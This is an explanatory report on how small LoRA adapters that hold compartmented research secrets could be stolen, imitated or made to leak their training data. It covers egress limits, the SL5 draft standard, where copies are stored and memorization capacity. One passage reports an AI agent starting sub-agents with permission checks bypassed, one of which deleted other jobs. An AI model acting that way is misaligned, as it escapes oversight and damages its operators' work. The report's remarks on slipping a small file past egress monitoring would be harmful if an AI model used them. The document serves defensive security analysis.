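# Training-data leakage and theft risk of small adapters that hold compartmented secrets

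## What is a compartment adapter, and what would a thief be taking?

A compartment adapter is a small file of trained weights that gives a language model knowledge of one restricted body of information. Suppose an AI lab has ten secret research projects and wants AI agents to help with all of them. The lab treats each project as a compartment, meaning information open only to those with a specific need to know it. If it trains one model on everything, an agent assigned to project 3 can disclose project 7 to anyone who asks. If it trains a separate model for each project, it has to store and run ten full models. The lab can use less storage and computing by keeping one shared model with no project secrets in it, training a small add-on (the compartment adapter) for each project, and loading each add-on only for the people and agents cleared for that project.

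The drawback is that the lab has put a large part of what it knows about a project into one small file, which someone may copy out of its systems without authorisation (exfiltration). The harm would depend on what training put into the file, whether the thief also has the shared model, and what he wants.

### How the file comes to be small

A language model consists of numbers called weights, most of them arranged in large matrices. A developer sets the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It is usually supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce given target answers, but it can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model has generated itself. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each project would need its own file as large as the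 base model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the commonest way around this, and it dates from the paper *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the base model and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix that the developer wants to adapt. In the notation that Tan, Du and Feng (2026) use in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (a/r)BA

Here W is the frozen matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns. B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scale. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks. Only A and B change in training, so adapting one matrix means training r(d_in + d_out) weights.

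For an input x, the layer computes Wx and adds (a/r)BAx. Because the adapter's term is added separately, software can attach it for one request and drop it for the next, leaving W in place. Developers normally start B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base, and training then builds up the term (a/r)BA. That term is the weight difference, meaning the change that fine-tuning made to the base model, and an adapter file contains nothing else of substance. The tradeoff for the saving is that BA, though it has the same shape as W, can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions.

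In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, the query and value matrices in each attention layer measure 4,096 by 4,096, according to *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025). Full fine-tuning of one such matrix can change all 16.8 million of its weights. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 1/128 as many.

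A whole adapter covers many matrices. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) lists 20 million weights for a rank-8 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama-2-7B. The count is proportional to rank, so a rank-16 adapter has about 40 million weights, or about 0.6% of the model. The formula in *Turbo Connection* (2026) gives 41.9 million at the same rank for the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B. A developer can also adapt fewer matrices. Most experiments in *LoRA* adapted only the query and value matrices, which on Llama-2-7B would come to 8.4 million weights at rank 16. At two bytes per weight, 40 million weights fill about 80 megabytes, which an ordinary internet connection can transfer quickly.

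These counts are for models far smaller than a leading lab would use, and such labs do not usually publish the dimensions of their matrices. For a square matrix of width d, the adapter's share is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank the share falls as the model gets wider. It is less clear whether a lab would stay at rank 16 for a large and intricate secret.

### Where the design comes from

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proposed the arrangement in *AdapterSwap* (2024). In their motivating example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a fictitious hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patient records, while the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supply spending, without seeing any patient's details.

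The system first partitions the data by access category, splitting large categories further so that each piece is small enough to train on. It then trains one LoRA adapter per piece on a shared base model. Because each piece is used to train only one adapter, that adapter can inherit the access rules of its data. A retriever, which is a small separate model, predicts which adapter best suits a query. It turns held-out samples from each piece into numerical vectors and learns where each piece's vectors cluster. When a user sends a query, the retriever ranks the adapters, and the system removes those the user may not use and applies the highest-ranked one left to the base model. If the organisation later has to delete a document, it retrains only the adapter that was trained on it.

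To test this, Fleshman and colleagues took pages from 21 websites, treated each site as its own access category, and trained rank-64 adapters on four open models of about 7 billion weights. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (word pieces) the model is choosing from, so a perplexity of 1 would mean it had memorized the text.

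| Base model | All adapters available | Right adapter withheld | Right adapter, trained on the document | Right adapter, retrained without the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Withholding the right adapter works as access control because it takes away most of the model's ability to complete the restricted documents. The protection is only as strong as the rule against loading forbidden adapters. The last two columns matter more for theft. When the experimenters removed the test documents from the training data and retrained the adapter, perplexity on Mistral-7B rose from 1.4 to 15.4. So the adapter had mostly learned those particular documents, and much less about the website in general. Both a cleared user and a thief would want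 that knowledge of the documents. Fleshman and colleagues did not test what someone who copied an adapter could recover.

According to the paper, a deletion forces the organisation to retrain weights amounting to less than 0.1% of the base model. That figure is too low. A rank-64 adapter on all linear layers of Llama-2-7B has about 160 million weights, or 2.4% of the base model, so its file is larger than the paper's figure implies.

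Later work mostly deals with users who hold several clearances. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same one-adapter-per-domain layout and includes government clearance levels among its examples. In its tests, running several adapters at once and averaging their effects ruined performance beyond two domains. Merging the adapters into one file worked better, and training a new adapter on each combination of domains that some user is allowed to see worked best. Ten projects have 1,023 possible combinations, though Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. A combined adapter also puts several compartments back into one file, which partly undoes the separation.

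*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) selects the adapter that responds most strongly to the input. This avoids training a retriever on data from every compartment, since that retriever could itself leak something about each of them. All the adapters share one random, frozen A matrix, so any secret information is in B.

All of these are research systems. There appears to be no public account of an AI lab that keeps its own research secrets in adapters, and the ten-project lab is hypothetical. The nearest commercial case is Microsoft's Copilot Tuning. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that a user should get a fine-tuned model only if he has permission to read every document used to train it. This is the compartment rule, whether or not the fine-tuned model is an adapter. The paper reports that Copilot Tuning applies a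 version of the rule to customers' internal documents. Microsoft has described the product as in early access for a limited set of customers, with wider access planned for April 2026.

Instead of using adapters, a lab might build removable modules into a model during pretraining and train each on one sensitive field, such as virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two Anthropic researchers, take this approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They worry that LoRA may lack the capacity to learn whole capabilities at the scale of pretraining. Their modules performed well in models of up to 5 billion weights, but a lab can hardly repeat pretraining every time it starts a project, so an adapter is the natural choice for projects added later.

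### Why a lab would put research secrets into weights

The secrets that matter most in the ten-project lab are algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods applied after pretraining, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. The report recommends compartments as the main way to protect them.

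Much of this knowledge is already in documents, so a lab could let its agents look it up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store and pastes the relevant passages into the model's prompt. Fleshman and colleagues list several drawbacks of relying on this method. A prompt has limited room, while each of their adapters represented more than 50 million tokens of text on average. Long prompts are also slow to process, and models use the middle of them less well than the ends. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage. Bhatt and colleagues likewise hold that fine-tuning embeds a field's knowledge more effectively than retrieval, which they see as a supplement.

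These arguments come from people who build fine-tuning systems, and the *AdapterSwap* experiments did not include a comparison with retrieval. The case for an adapter also depends on the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights fit into a few sentences. An agent can read those in its prompt, so there is little reason to train an adapter on them. An adapter makes more sense for a project with a large private codebase and years of experiment logs, where the useful knowledge is spread over thousands of records and an agent needs a working sense of what has been tried and what tends to fail. Work on enterprise and web text makes it plausible that agents doing frontier research would benefit in this way, but no public experiment has measured it.

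The RAND report also contrasts insights with model weights. A lab can lock a weight file on a few guarded servers, while insights are scattered across code, chat messages and people's heads. This contrast is weaker for a compartment adapter, which gathers scattered know-how into a single file. Guards can then watch that one file, but a thief also needs to take only that file, and the scattered copies still exist.

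### Who the thief is and what the lab loses

"Theft" can describe three quite different positions.

- A thief may hold both the adapter file and the base model. He need not have stolen both: if the lab built on an open model such as Llama, he can download the base. He can then reconstruct W′ exactly, query it as often as he likes with nobody watching, inspect its weights and train it further.
- A thief may hold the file alone. He has A and B for every adapted matrix and can multiply them to get the weight difference, but he lacks W and cannot run the model as the lab ran it. A lab puts him in this position when its base model is private and better guarded than its adapters.
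- A thief may hold no file at all and only send queries to the running system, perhaps through a borrowed account, and read the answers.

Published work on access control mostly covers attackers who can only send queries. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, describe LOCKET, a system in which a secret token in the prompt determines whether an adapter that reveals private data or one that masks it will answer. They list as an advantage that sensitive knowledge is "confined to adapter artifacts", but their attacker sees only the system's responses, not the adapter's weights. Jayaraman and colleagues likewise audit their system by sending it queries under different users' credentials. These results do not apply to a stolen file, because a gate that decides which adapter to load cannot stop someone who already has the adapter. Theft is also harder to recover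 from, since an operator can revoke and replace a leaked LOCKET key but cannot revoke a copied file.

The smallest loss is usually that the thief learns that a record was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference, and it requires him to already have the record. Against the ten-project lab, he might test a few published papers or a suspected partner's dataset, and infer what project 7 is about from which ones were in the training data.

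Extraction goes further, because the thief recovers the content of training records he does not already have, such as an experiment log or a training recipe. Most people picture this when they hear that a model has leaked its data.

The thief may also gain the trained skill. If he can run the adapted model, he can ask it to plan or debug a training run, and so profit from the secret technique without recovering any documents. Bhatt and colleagues make a related point about ordinary employees, that a model can disclose restricted material in paraphrase even if it has memorised none of it word for word. The skill's value depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen model is usable at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every later model its new owner builds, if he has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. An adapter trained on an insight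 might give him either benefit, since he can use it as it is or question it until he understands the technique.

An adapter can protect well against one of these losses and poorly against another. Shaaban and Elmahallawy measure leakage by membership inference and by whether an attacker can extract personal details such as names and email addresses. These measures suit a hospital or a bank. A lab worried about a training recipe would also need to know whether the adapted model explains the recipe when simply asked.

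## How much easier is an adapter to steal than a whole model?

An adapter is far quicker to copy out of a guarded network than the model it modifies, because copying time at a fixed transfer rate is proportional to file size. An 80-megabyte adapter takes 1/175 as long to copy as its 14-gigabyte base model. But the adapter may be easier or harder to reach than the base model, depending on where the lab keeps copies and who can open them. Someone who can query the running system may also be able to imitate the adapter without taking any file.

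### Why size protects model weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The larger the model, the longer a thief who has already broken in needs to copy out its weights, and the more chances defenders have to notice the theft.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. Many of its more than 100 security controls were standard practice elsewhere, but it singled this one out as more specific to protecting weights. The limits take advantage of the weights' large size, and security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed, even after compromising much of its other security. *Activating AI Safety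 Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the control as experimental and says the company might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Anthropic used the same reasoning in later statements. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits first in a list of ten controls and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Neither report includes sophisticated insiders, or nation-state attackers with novel methods, among the thieves these controls should stop.

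Progress towards isolated networks has been slower. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it was sceptical such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference systems (the ones that answer queries) in isolation soon.

Anthropic did not give a figure for the cap in its announcement, so the table below assumes one megabyte per second for illustration. It also assumes two bytes per weight and a thief who can use all the bandwidth the cap allows.

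| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B, query and value matrices only | 17 MB | 17 seconds |
| Rank-16 adapter on all linear layers | 80 MB | 80 seconds |
| Rank-64 adapter on all linear layers | 320 MB | 5.3 minutes |
| Ten rank-16 adapters, one per project | 800 MB | 13 minutes |
| The whole 7-billion-weight base model | 14 GB | 3.9 hours |
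| A model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 23 days |

A cap of one megabyte per second allows 86.4 gigabytes out each day. The 80-megabyte adapter is less than a thousandth of that, so someone monitoring daily totals would probably not notice it among ordinary traffic. Sending out the trillion-weight model would use the entire allowance for more than three weeks, the sort of anomaly Anthropic describes looking for.

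The adapters in the table belong to a small model, and a frontier lab's would be larger. If an adapter on the trillion-weight model had the same 0.6% share of the weights as a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B, it would fill 12 gigabytes and take 3.3 hours to steal. A rank-16 adapter on the larger model would probably have a smaller share. Either way, stealing the adapter would take minutes or hours, compared with weeks for the whole model.

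### A draft standard that depends on the size gap

The most detailed public plan for using egress limits comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a 2024 RAND report's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

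The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no external connections, where the lab does its research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and inference. Hardware at each enclave's edge caps the outbound flow of data. The cap is physical, so it should hold even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected.

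For this control, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they require alternative controls wherever that assumption fails.

A cap on how fast data can leave the enclave can easily fail to protect an adapter, because a cap high enough for legitimate output may also let the adapter out within minutes. Suppose that a thousand agents run inside the enclave and each writes 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, for a total of 200 kilobytes a second. At that rate, it would take almost four months to send out a two-terabyte model, but less than seven minutes to send out an 80-megabyte adapter.

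The lab then has to rely on the enclave's other rules, so it matters whether the adapter is inside. Inside an enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed software may run, and nobody may code interactively. Two people must authorise operations on weights, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance. Outside the enclave, but still on the disconnected network, the draft allows much more freedom because researchers and AI agents need to try out code that nobody has fully reviewed.

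An adapter for one of the most sensitive models would sit inside the more guarded layer, because fine-tuning and inference on that model happen there. The draft places lower-risk models outside it. If the ten-project lab built its adapters on a small open model, it might put its research secrets in the less guarded layer because the base model is harmless. But the draft's list of assets to protect includes AI research that could help an adversary build comparable systems, so a careful lab could treat the adapter as sensitive because of what it contains.

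Moving adapters between sites raises a similar problem. The draft requires any transfer over the outbound cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A full model would exceed the cap but a small adapter might not, so staff could get used to sending adapters over the network.

Moving the adapter inside would still leave the experiment logs that trained it in the outer layer, where a thief could take them instead.

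### Could a lab tighten the limit to the size of an adapter?

A lab can lower its cap on outgoing data if it can compress its legitimate output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a defence because text written by a language model compresses very well and model weights generally do not.

Their method uses a language model to predict each next token, and encodes likely tokens in fewer bits than unlikely ones. The receiver runs the same model to decompress the text. They sorted a large collection of chatbot conversations by topic, trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B on ten of the topics, and compressed conversations held back from training. The base model alone compressed the text to 18% of its original size, counting each uncompressed token as roughly 16 bits. Adding the adapter for the right topic reduced this to 9%.

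For the thousand agents above, that compression would cut the required flow from 200 kilobytes a second to about 9. If the lab then set its cap at 10 kilobytes a second, stealing the two-terabyte model would take more than six years, while stealing the adapter would take 2.2 hours, up from about a minute. So compression greatly strengthens the protection of a large model but does little to protect the adapter.

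To make stealing an 80-megabyte adapter take 23 days, the cap would have to be about 40 bytes a second. With the best compression in that experiment, that would carry a little over 200 tokens a second, enough for about four of the thousand agents. Rinberg and colleagues also found that asking a model to rewrite its answers to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible roughly halved their compressed size. Even if this saving fully added to the first, the cap would support fewer than ten agents.

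In a more extreme scheme, a small model drafts an answer, sends a large model ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, and revises it using the replies, which carry only ten bits across the boundary. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard multidisciplinary test, and were ones the small model had failed and the large one had solved. The small model got 7.9% of them right after this exchange, compared with 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The large model could also see the reference answer while it replied, which it could not do in real use. A channel this narrow might carry occasional checks on someone else's work, but it could not carry the code and analysis a lab would want from a project agent.

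The compressor works best when it has learned from similar text, and both the sender and the receiver need a copy. An adapter trained on project 7's logs would probably compress project 7's output very well, but the receiver's copy would put the secret outside the enclave. The lab could instead train the compressor on harmless text and accept weaker compression. In the chatbot experiment, adapters for the wrong topics still compressed the text to 13% of its original size on average.

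The limits also don't restrict what the permitted traffic contains. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that slowing the bulk theft of weights does not prevent small secrets from leaking.

### Where the copies are and who can reach them

Transfer time matters only once a thief has found a copy he can open. The table lists where an organisation that trains and serves adapters would ordinarily have copies. The list is an inference from how such systems generally work, and any particular lab may differ.

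| Place | Why a copy is there | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Training software saves the adapter at intervals, often near the documents it learns from | The project's engineers, the staff who run the computing cluster, and AI agents working for either |
| Registry (the catalogue from which servers fetch adapters) | Servers need one place to find the current version | Every machine that may serve the adapter, and the staff who publish new versions |
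| Backups | Storage systems copy files automatically | Storage administrators, and sometimes an outside cloud company |
| Serving memory | A server has to load the adapter to answer with it | The server's operators, and anyone who has broken into it |

Base models have copies in the same kinds of places, but people tend not to make casual copies of a two-terabyte model because it is awkward to handle, whereas an engineer can put an 80-megabyte adapter on a laptop to look into a bug. If the lab deletes a document and retrains the adapter without it, as in the *AdapterSwap* design, last month's backup still contains the old adapter, which was trained on that document.

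Several of Anthropic's controls would work equally well on a small file. The February 2026 list includes approval by a second employee before anyone can access weights, a rule that only approved company devices may connect to the systems that hold them, and technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter. An adapter lacks the protection that a large file size gives a whole model, but these controls can still protect it if the lab applies them to adapters as it does to its main models.

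A lab that decides how to guard a model by how dangerous the model is might well give a compartment adapter too little protection, because that rule takes no account of the secret in the file. Anthropic reserves its stricter tier of safeguards for models that could give meaningful help with serious harms, which is sensible if the worry is misuse of a powerful model. Its February inventory has a category for miscellaneous fine-tuned models, made by the company or its customers, and the most capable base model in that category, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not require the stricter tier. Anthropic's May 2025 report does say that its wider security programme covers customer data and intellectual property other than weights, so a fine-tuned model outside the stricter tier is not necessarily poorly guarded.

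The people who run the machines are the hardest to guard against. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and it leaves such people out of scope. In the ten-project lab, many of the engineers who train and serve adapters would fit this definition. An engineer with no clearance for project 7 might still be able to copy its adapter file.

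AI agents add to the number of insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. No automated monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. If an agent had only read and copied a small file, there would have been no such damage for staff to notice.

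Outside companies may hold copies too, because Anthropic offers its models through several cloud providers. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's May 2025 report requires third-party partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and audit logs. A lab that rents its computers would need the same assurance for every place that stores or loads an adapter.

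### Imitating an adapter without taking the file

Someone without access to a copy of the adapter can still query the model and train an imitation on its answers. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works against LoRA adapters on image classifiers. They trained rank-4 adapters for ViT-Base, a standard image-recognition model, one for each of five public datasets of subjects such as bird species, indoor scenes and food.

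The attacker in the experiment knew the category names and could submit pictures and see the model's scores, but he had none of the training images. A language model wrote varied descriptions of each category, an image generator made pictures from them, and the attacker trained his own rank-4 adapter to reproduce the victim model's outputs. In the more selective version of the attack, he submitted only pictures for which his copy had low confidence or predicted a category other than the intended one. He was limited to 10,000 queries.

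Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. The selective attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Success rate, same base model | Success rate, different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 96.6% | 76.1% |
| General objects | 94.5% | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 88.7% | 62.0% |
| Food | 91.1% | 88.5% | 48.9% |
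| Birds | 88.1% | 83.1% | 56.9% |

The 96.6% in the paper's abstract is the best result on one dataset, where the attacker had the same base model as the victim. With a different base, the highest result was 76.1%, although the abstract's wording suggests that the attacker could do as well. Some of that gap may come from the quality of the second base, which was trained on a smaller image dataset with another method.

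Whether the attacker has the same base model matters more than how sophisticated the attack is. An older technique that queries the victim model with ordinary photographs reached 92.6% on indoor scenes with the same base and 48.9% without it. This gives a lab some reason to prefer a private base model even if it worries only about theft through queries. Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the operator trains two adapters to give different scores and picks one at random for each query. On the bird dataset, this lowered the selective attack's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the attacker had the same base, so the attack still worked fairly well.

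It is unclear how far this applies to secrets held in a language model. The image attacker had a complete list of what the adapter could recognise, and a public image generator could draw everything on it. A thief who wants project 7's training recipe has no such list, and no public tool can produce examples of unpublished experiments. His imitation would cover only the subjects he thought to ask about. However, each answer from a language model can contain pages of explanation, while the classifier returned only a set of scores. The image attack copied the adapter's skill but never recovered the victim's training pictures or adapter file.

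Some evidence comes from distillation of whole language models, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. Anthropic treats distillation by outsiders without permission as an attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and yields a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on its own production transcripts and measured the gain. When it replaced the model's visible working with shorter paraphrases, the gain clearly fell on the coding and hacking tests, with mixed results in biology. These tests measured general skills, so they do not show how many transcripts it would take to copy the contents of one secret project. However, an agent working on a project every day could produce 10,000 answers without attracting attention.

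Intruders have already obtained this kind of access to a leading lab's models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send queries to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. If the key had given access to a compartment adapter, two weeks would have been ample time for 10,000 queries.

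The theft of an adapter file might never enter the public record. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Whether a model is covered depends largely on how much it cost to train. An adapter on a small open model would probably not qualify, even if it held the lab's most valuable secret.

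## How much secret information can an adapter hold?

An adapter can hold far more information than most research secrets contain. In the most direct measurements so far, adapters stored at least two bits per trained weight, enough for an 80-megabyte adapter to hold about 10 megabytes of data. Training may use very little of that capacity. Depending on the data and the training method, an adapter can retain almost nothing specific to its examples or most of their content.

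### How to measure memory in bits

A model can produce a text without having memorized it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" The model may have seen the answer in training or calculated it. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), they therefore measure memorization by compression, using a language model's predictions to compress text as Rinberg and colleagues do. If the trained model compresses a document into fewer bits than a good model that never saw it, the number of bits saved measures how much the trained model memorized about that document.

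Tan and colleagues applied this idea to adapters in July 2026. They define the memorized bits of a sequence x as

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − L(x))

Q(x) is the probability that a reference with no information about the training set gives to x, so encoding x with the reference takes −log₂ Q(x) bits. The codelength L(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x with the help of the adapted model. If L(x) is larger than −log₂ Q(x), the sequence counts as zero.

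For ordinary text, nobody knows the ideal reference, and a shorter encoding could come from better modeling of the language as well as from memorization. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training adapters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a set of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to record, so each sequence contains 704 bits. Since no pattern helps to predict the next token, the adapted model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if the adapter has stored something about it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode, so the adapter has memorized 640 bits.

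The fixed reference also keeps general learning out of the count. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open Alibaba model with half a billion weights, needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence because its predictions are fitted to real language. When Tan and colleagues gave its adapter too many sequences to learn in the time allowed, the number of bits needed for unseen random sequences fell to about 840. The adapter had learned the general pattern of the random data, but it had not brought any training sequence below the 704-bit reference, so the memorized total was zero.

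### Two to three bits per weight

To find an adapter's capacity, the experimenters trained it on increasingly large sets of random sequences and took the highest total number of bits it stored. Adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, and those on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. By comparison, Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, and Morris and colleagues had earlier found about 3.6 in models trained from scratch.

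These figures are well below the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to store each weight, and extra precision adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues measured 3.51 bits per weight in models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. In an earlier version of the adapter study, *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, rounding trained adapters from 32 to 16 bits per weight made them lose about 1% of what they had memorized. A thief could therefore halve the size of a 32-bit adapter file before sending it out and lose almost none of the memorized information.

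The capacity figures are lower bounds because they depend on how well the adapter was trained. In short runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the same random sequences, the adapter stored 57%, 76% or 86% of the bits, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the earlier version, extending training from 16,000 to 40,000 steps raised measured capacity by 10% to 24%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest dataset gave the highest measurement, so a larger one might have shown more capacity.

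Capacity also depends on which matrices the adapter modifies. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets every token draw on earlier ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. With a similar number of weights, MLP adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters, and over four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports the same pattern with real data. Its attention-only adapter with 250 million weights learned less well than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. Early LoRA adapters often modified only the query and value matrices, which are part of attention, so they may hold less than their size suggests.

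How much an adapter can memorize also depends on the base model. In the earlier version of their study, Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on the same random data over three frozen bases. It memorized 98% of the data on a base pretrained on Wikipedia text, 79% on one pretrained on artificial text without real structure, and 29% on one with random weights. Each figure comes from a single run, but differences this large make it risky to apply one model's bits-per-weight figure to another.

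That caution applies especially to frontier models, because the largest base model in these tests had only 1.5 billion weights. If the two-bits-per-weight figure held for a trillion-weight model, an adapter with 0.6% as many weights could hold 1.5 gigabytes. Nobody has published a measurement of adapter capacity at that scale.

### How many pages fit in ten megabytes?

Tan and colleagues multiply the 40 million weights in a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model by two bits per weight to get 80 million bits, or about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. If a page has 500 words and takes 3,000 bytes as plain text, that is about 3,300 pages.

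Ordinary text is compressible, so the adapter might hold many more pages than that. In the egress experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, a base model compressed chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or about 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-word page takes about 1,900 bits, and the adapter would hold roughly 40,000 pages. Private technical documents are probably harder to predict than chatbot conversations. If they took twice as many bits per page, the adapter would hold roughly 20,000 pages. Both estimates assume that training packs text into an adapter as efficiently as it packs random tokens, which the random-data experiments do not establish.

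The *AdapterSwap* results allow a rough check. On Mistral-7B, training the adapter on a document cut the document's perplexity from 15.4 to 1.4, which saves about 3.5 bits per token. Each adapter was trained on about 50 million tokens on average, so if the test documents were typical, each stored about 170 million bits. That is around one bit per weight for a rank-64 adapter on all linear layers. An adapter trained on real documents can apparently use a good part of its capacity.

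Large pretrained models have far less room per training token than a project adapter. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has room for about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot memorize more than a tiny fraction of its data. A project adapter with 80 million bits of room, trained on a million tokens of project documents, has 80 bits per token, many times what it needs. Evidence that large models remember little about a typical pretraining document therefore doesn't show that a compartment adapter will remember little about its own documents.

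### Room is not the same as use

An adapter with ample capacity may still store very little about its individual training examples. Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 2,000 arithmetic problems. To separate memorization from skill, they measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the training answers after training, and compared this with the reduction for answers to similar unseen problems. Only about 193 bits of the reduction were specific to the training examples, or about 0.1 bits per example.

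The adapter had about 2.2 million weights, so at two bits per weight it could hold more than 4 million bits. Training on arithmetic left most of this capacity unused because the answers follow from rules. Once an adapter has improved the model's use of those rules, memorizing individual answers helps little.

A test in the earlier version of the study also suggests that adapter size is a poor guide to leakage. Tan and colleagues hid short random secrets in a collection of documents and trained adapters of different ranks on it. Raising the rank from 4 to 16, and then from 16 to 64, quadrupled the number of weights each time. The first increase barely changed the number of bits the adapter stored and made the secrets hardly any easier to identify. The second raised the number of stored bits by half and made the secrets much easier to identify, with those that appeared most often in the documents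 ranking first among 10,000 candidates. The test compared only a few adapters, so it cannot establish a general rule.

### Secrets planted in the training data

Tan and colleagues tested what happens when training data contains facts that no rule can predict. They planted numerical codes for fictitious users among the training records. Each code appeared only as the target answer, never in a prompt, so a model could produce it later only by guessing or from memory. A random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits of information, and an eight-digit code contains 26.6.

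After supervised fine-tuning, the adapters kept 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones, or about 16 bits per eight-digit code. If the loss were spread evenly over the eight-digit codes, a thief would have to choose among about 1,600 possibilities for each one, down from 100 million. But an adapter may have stored some codes completely and others hardly at all.

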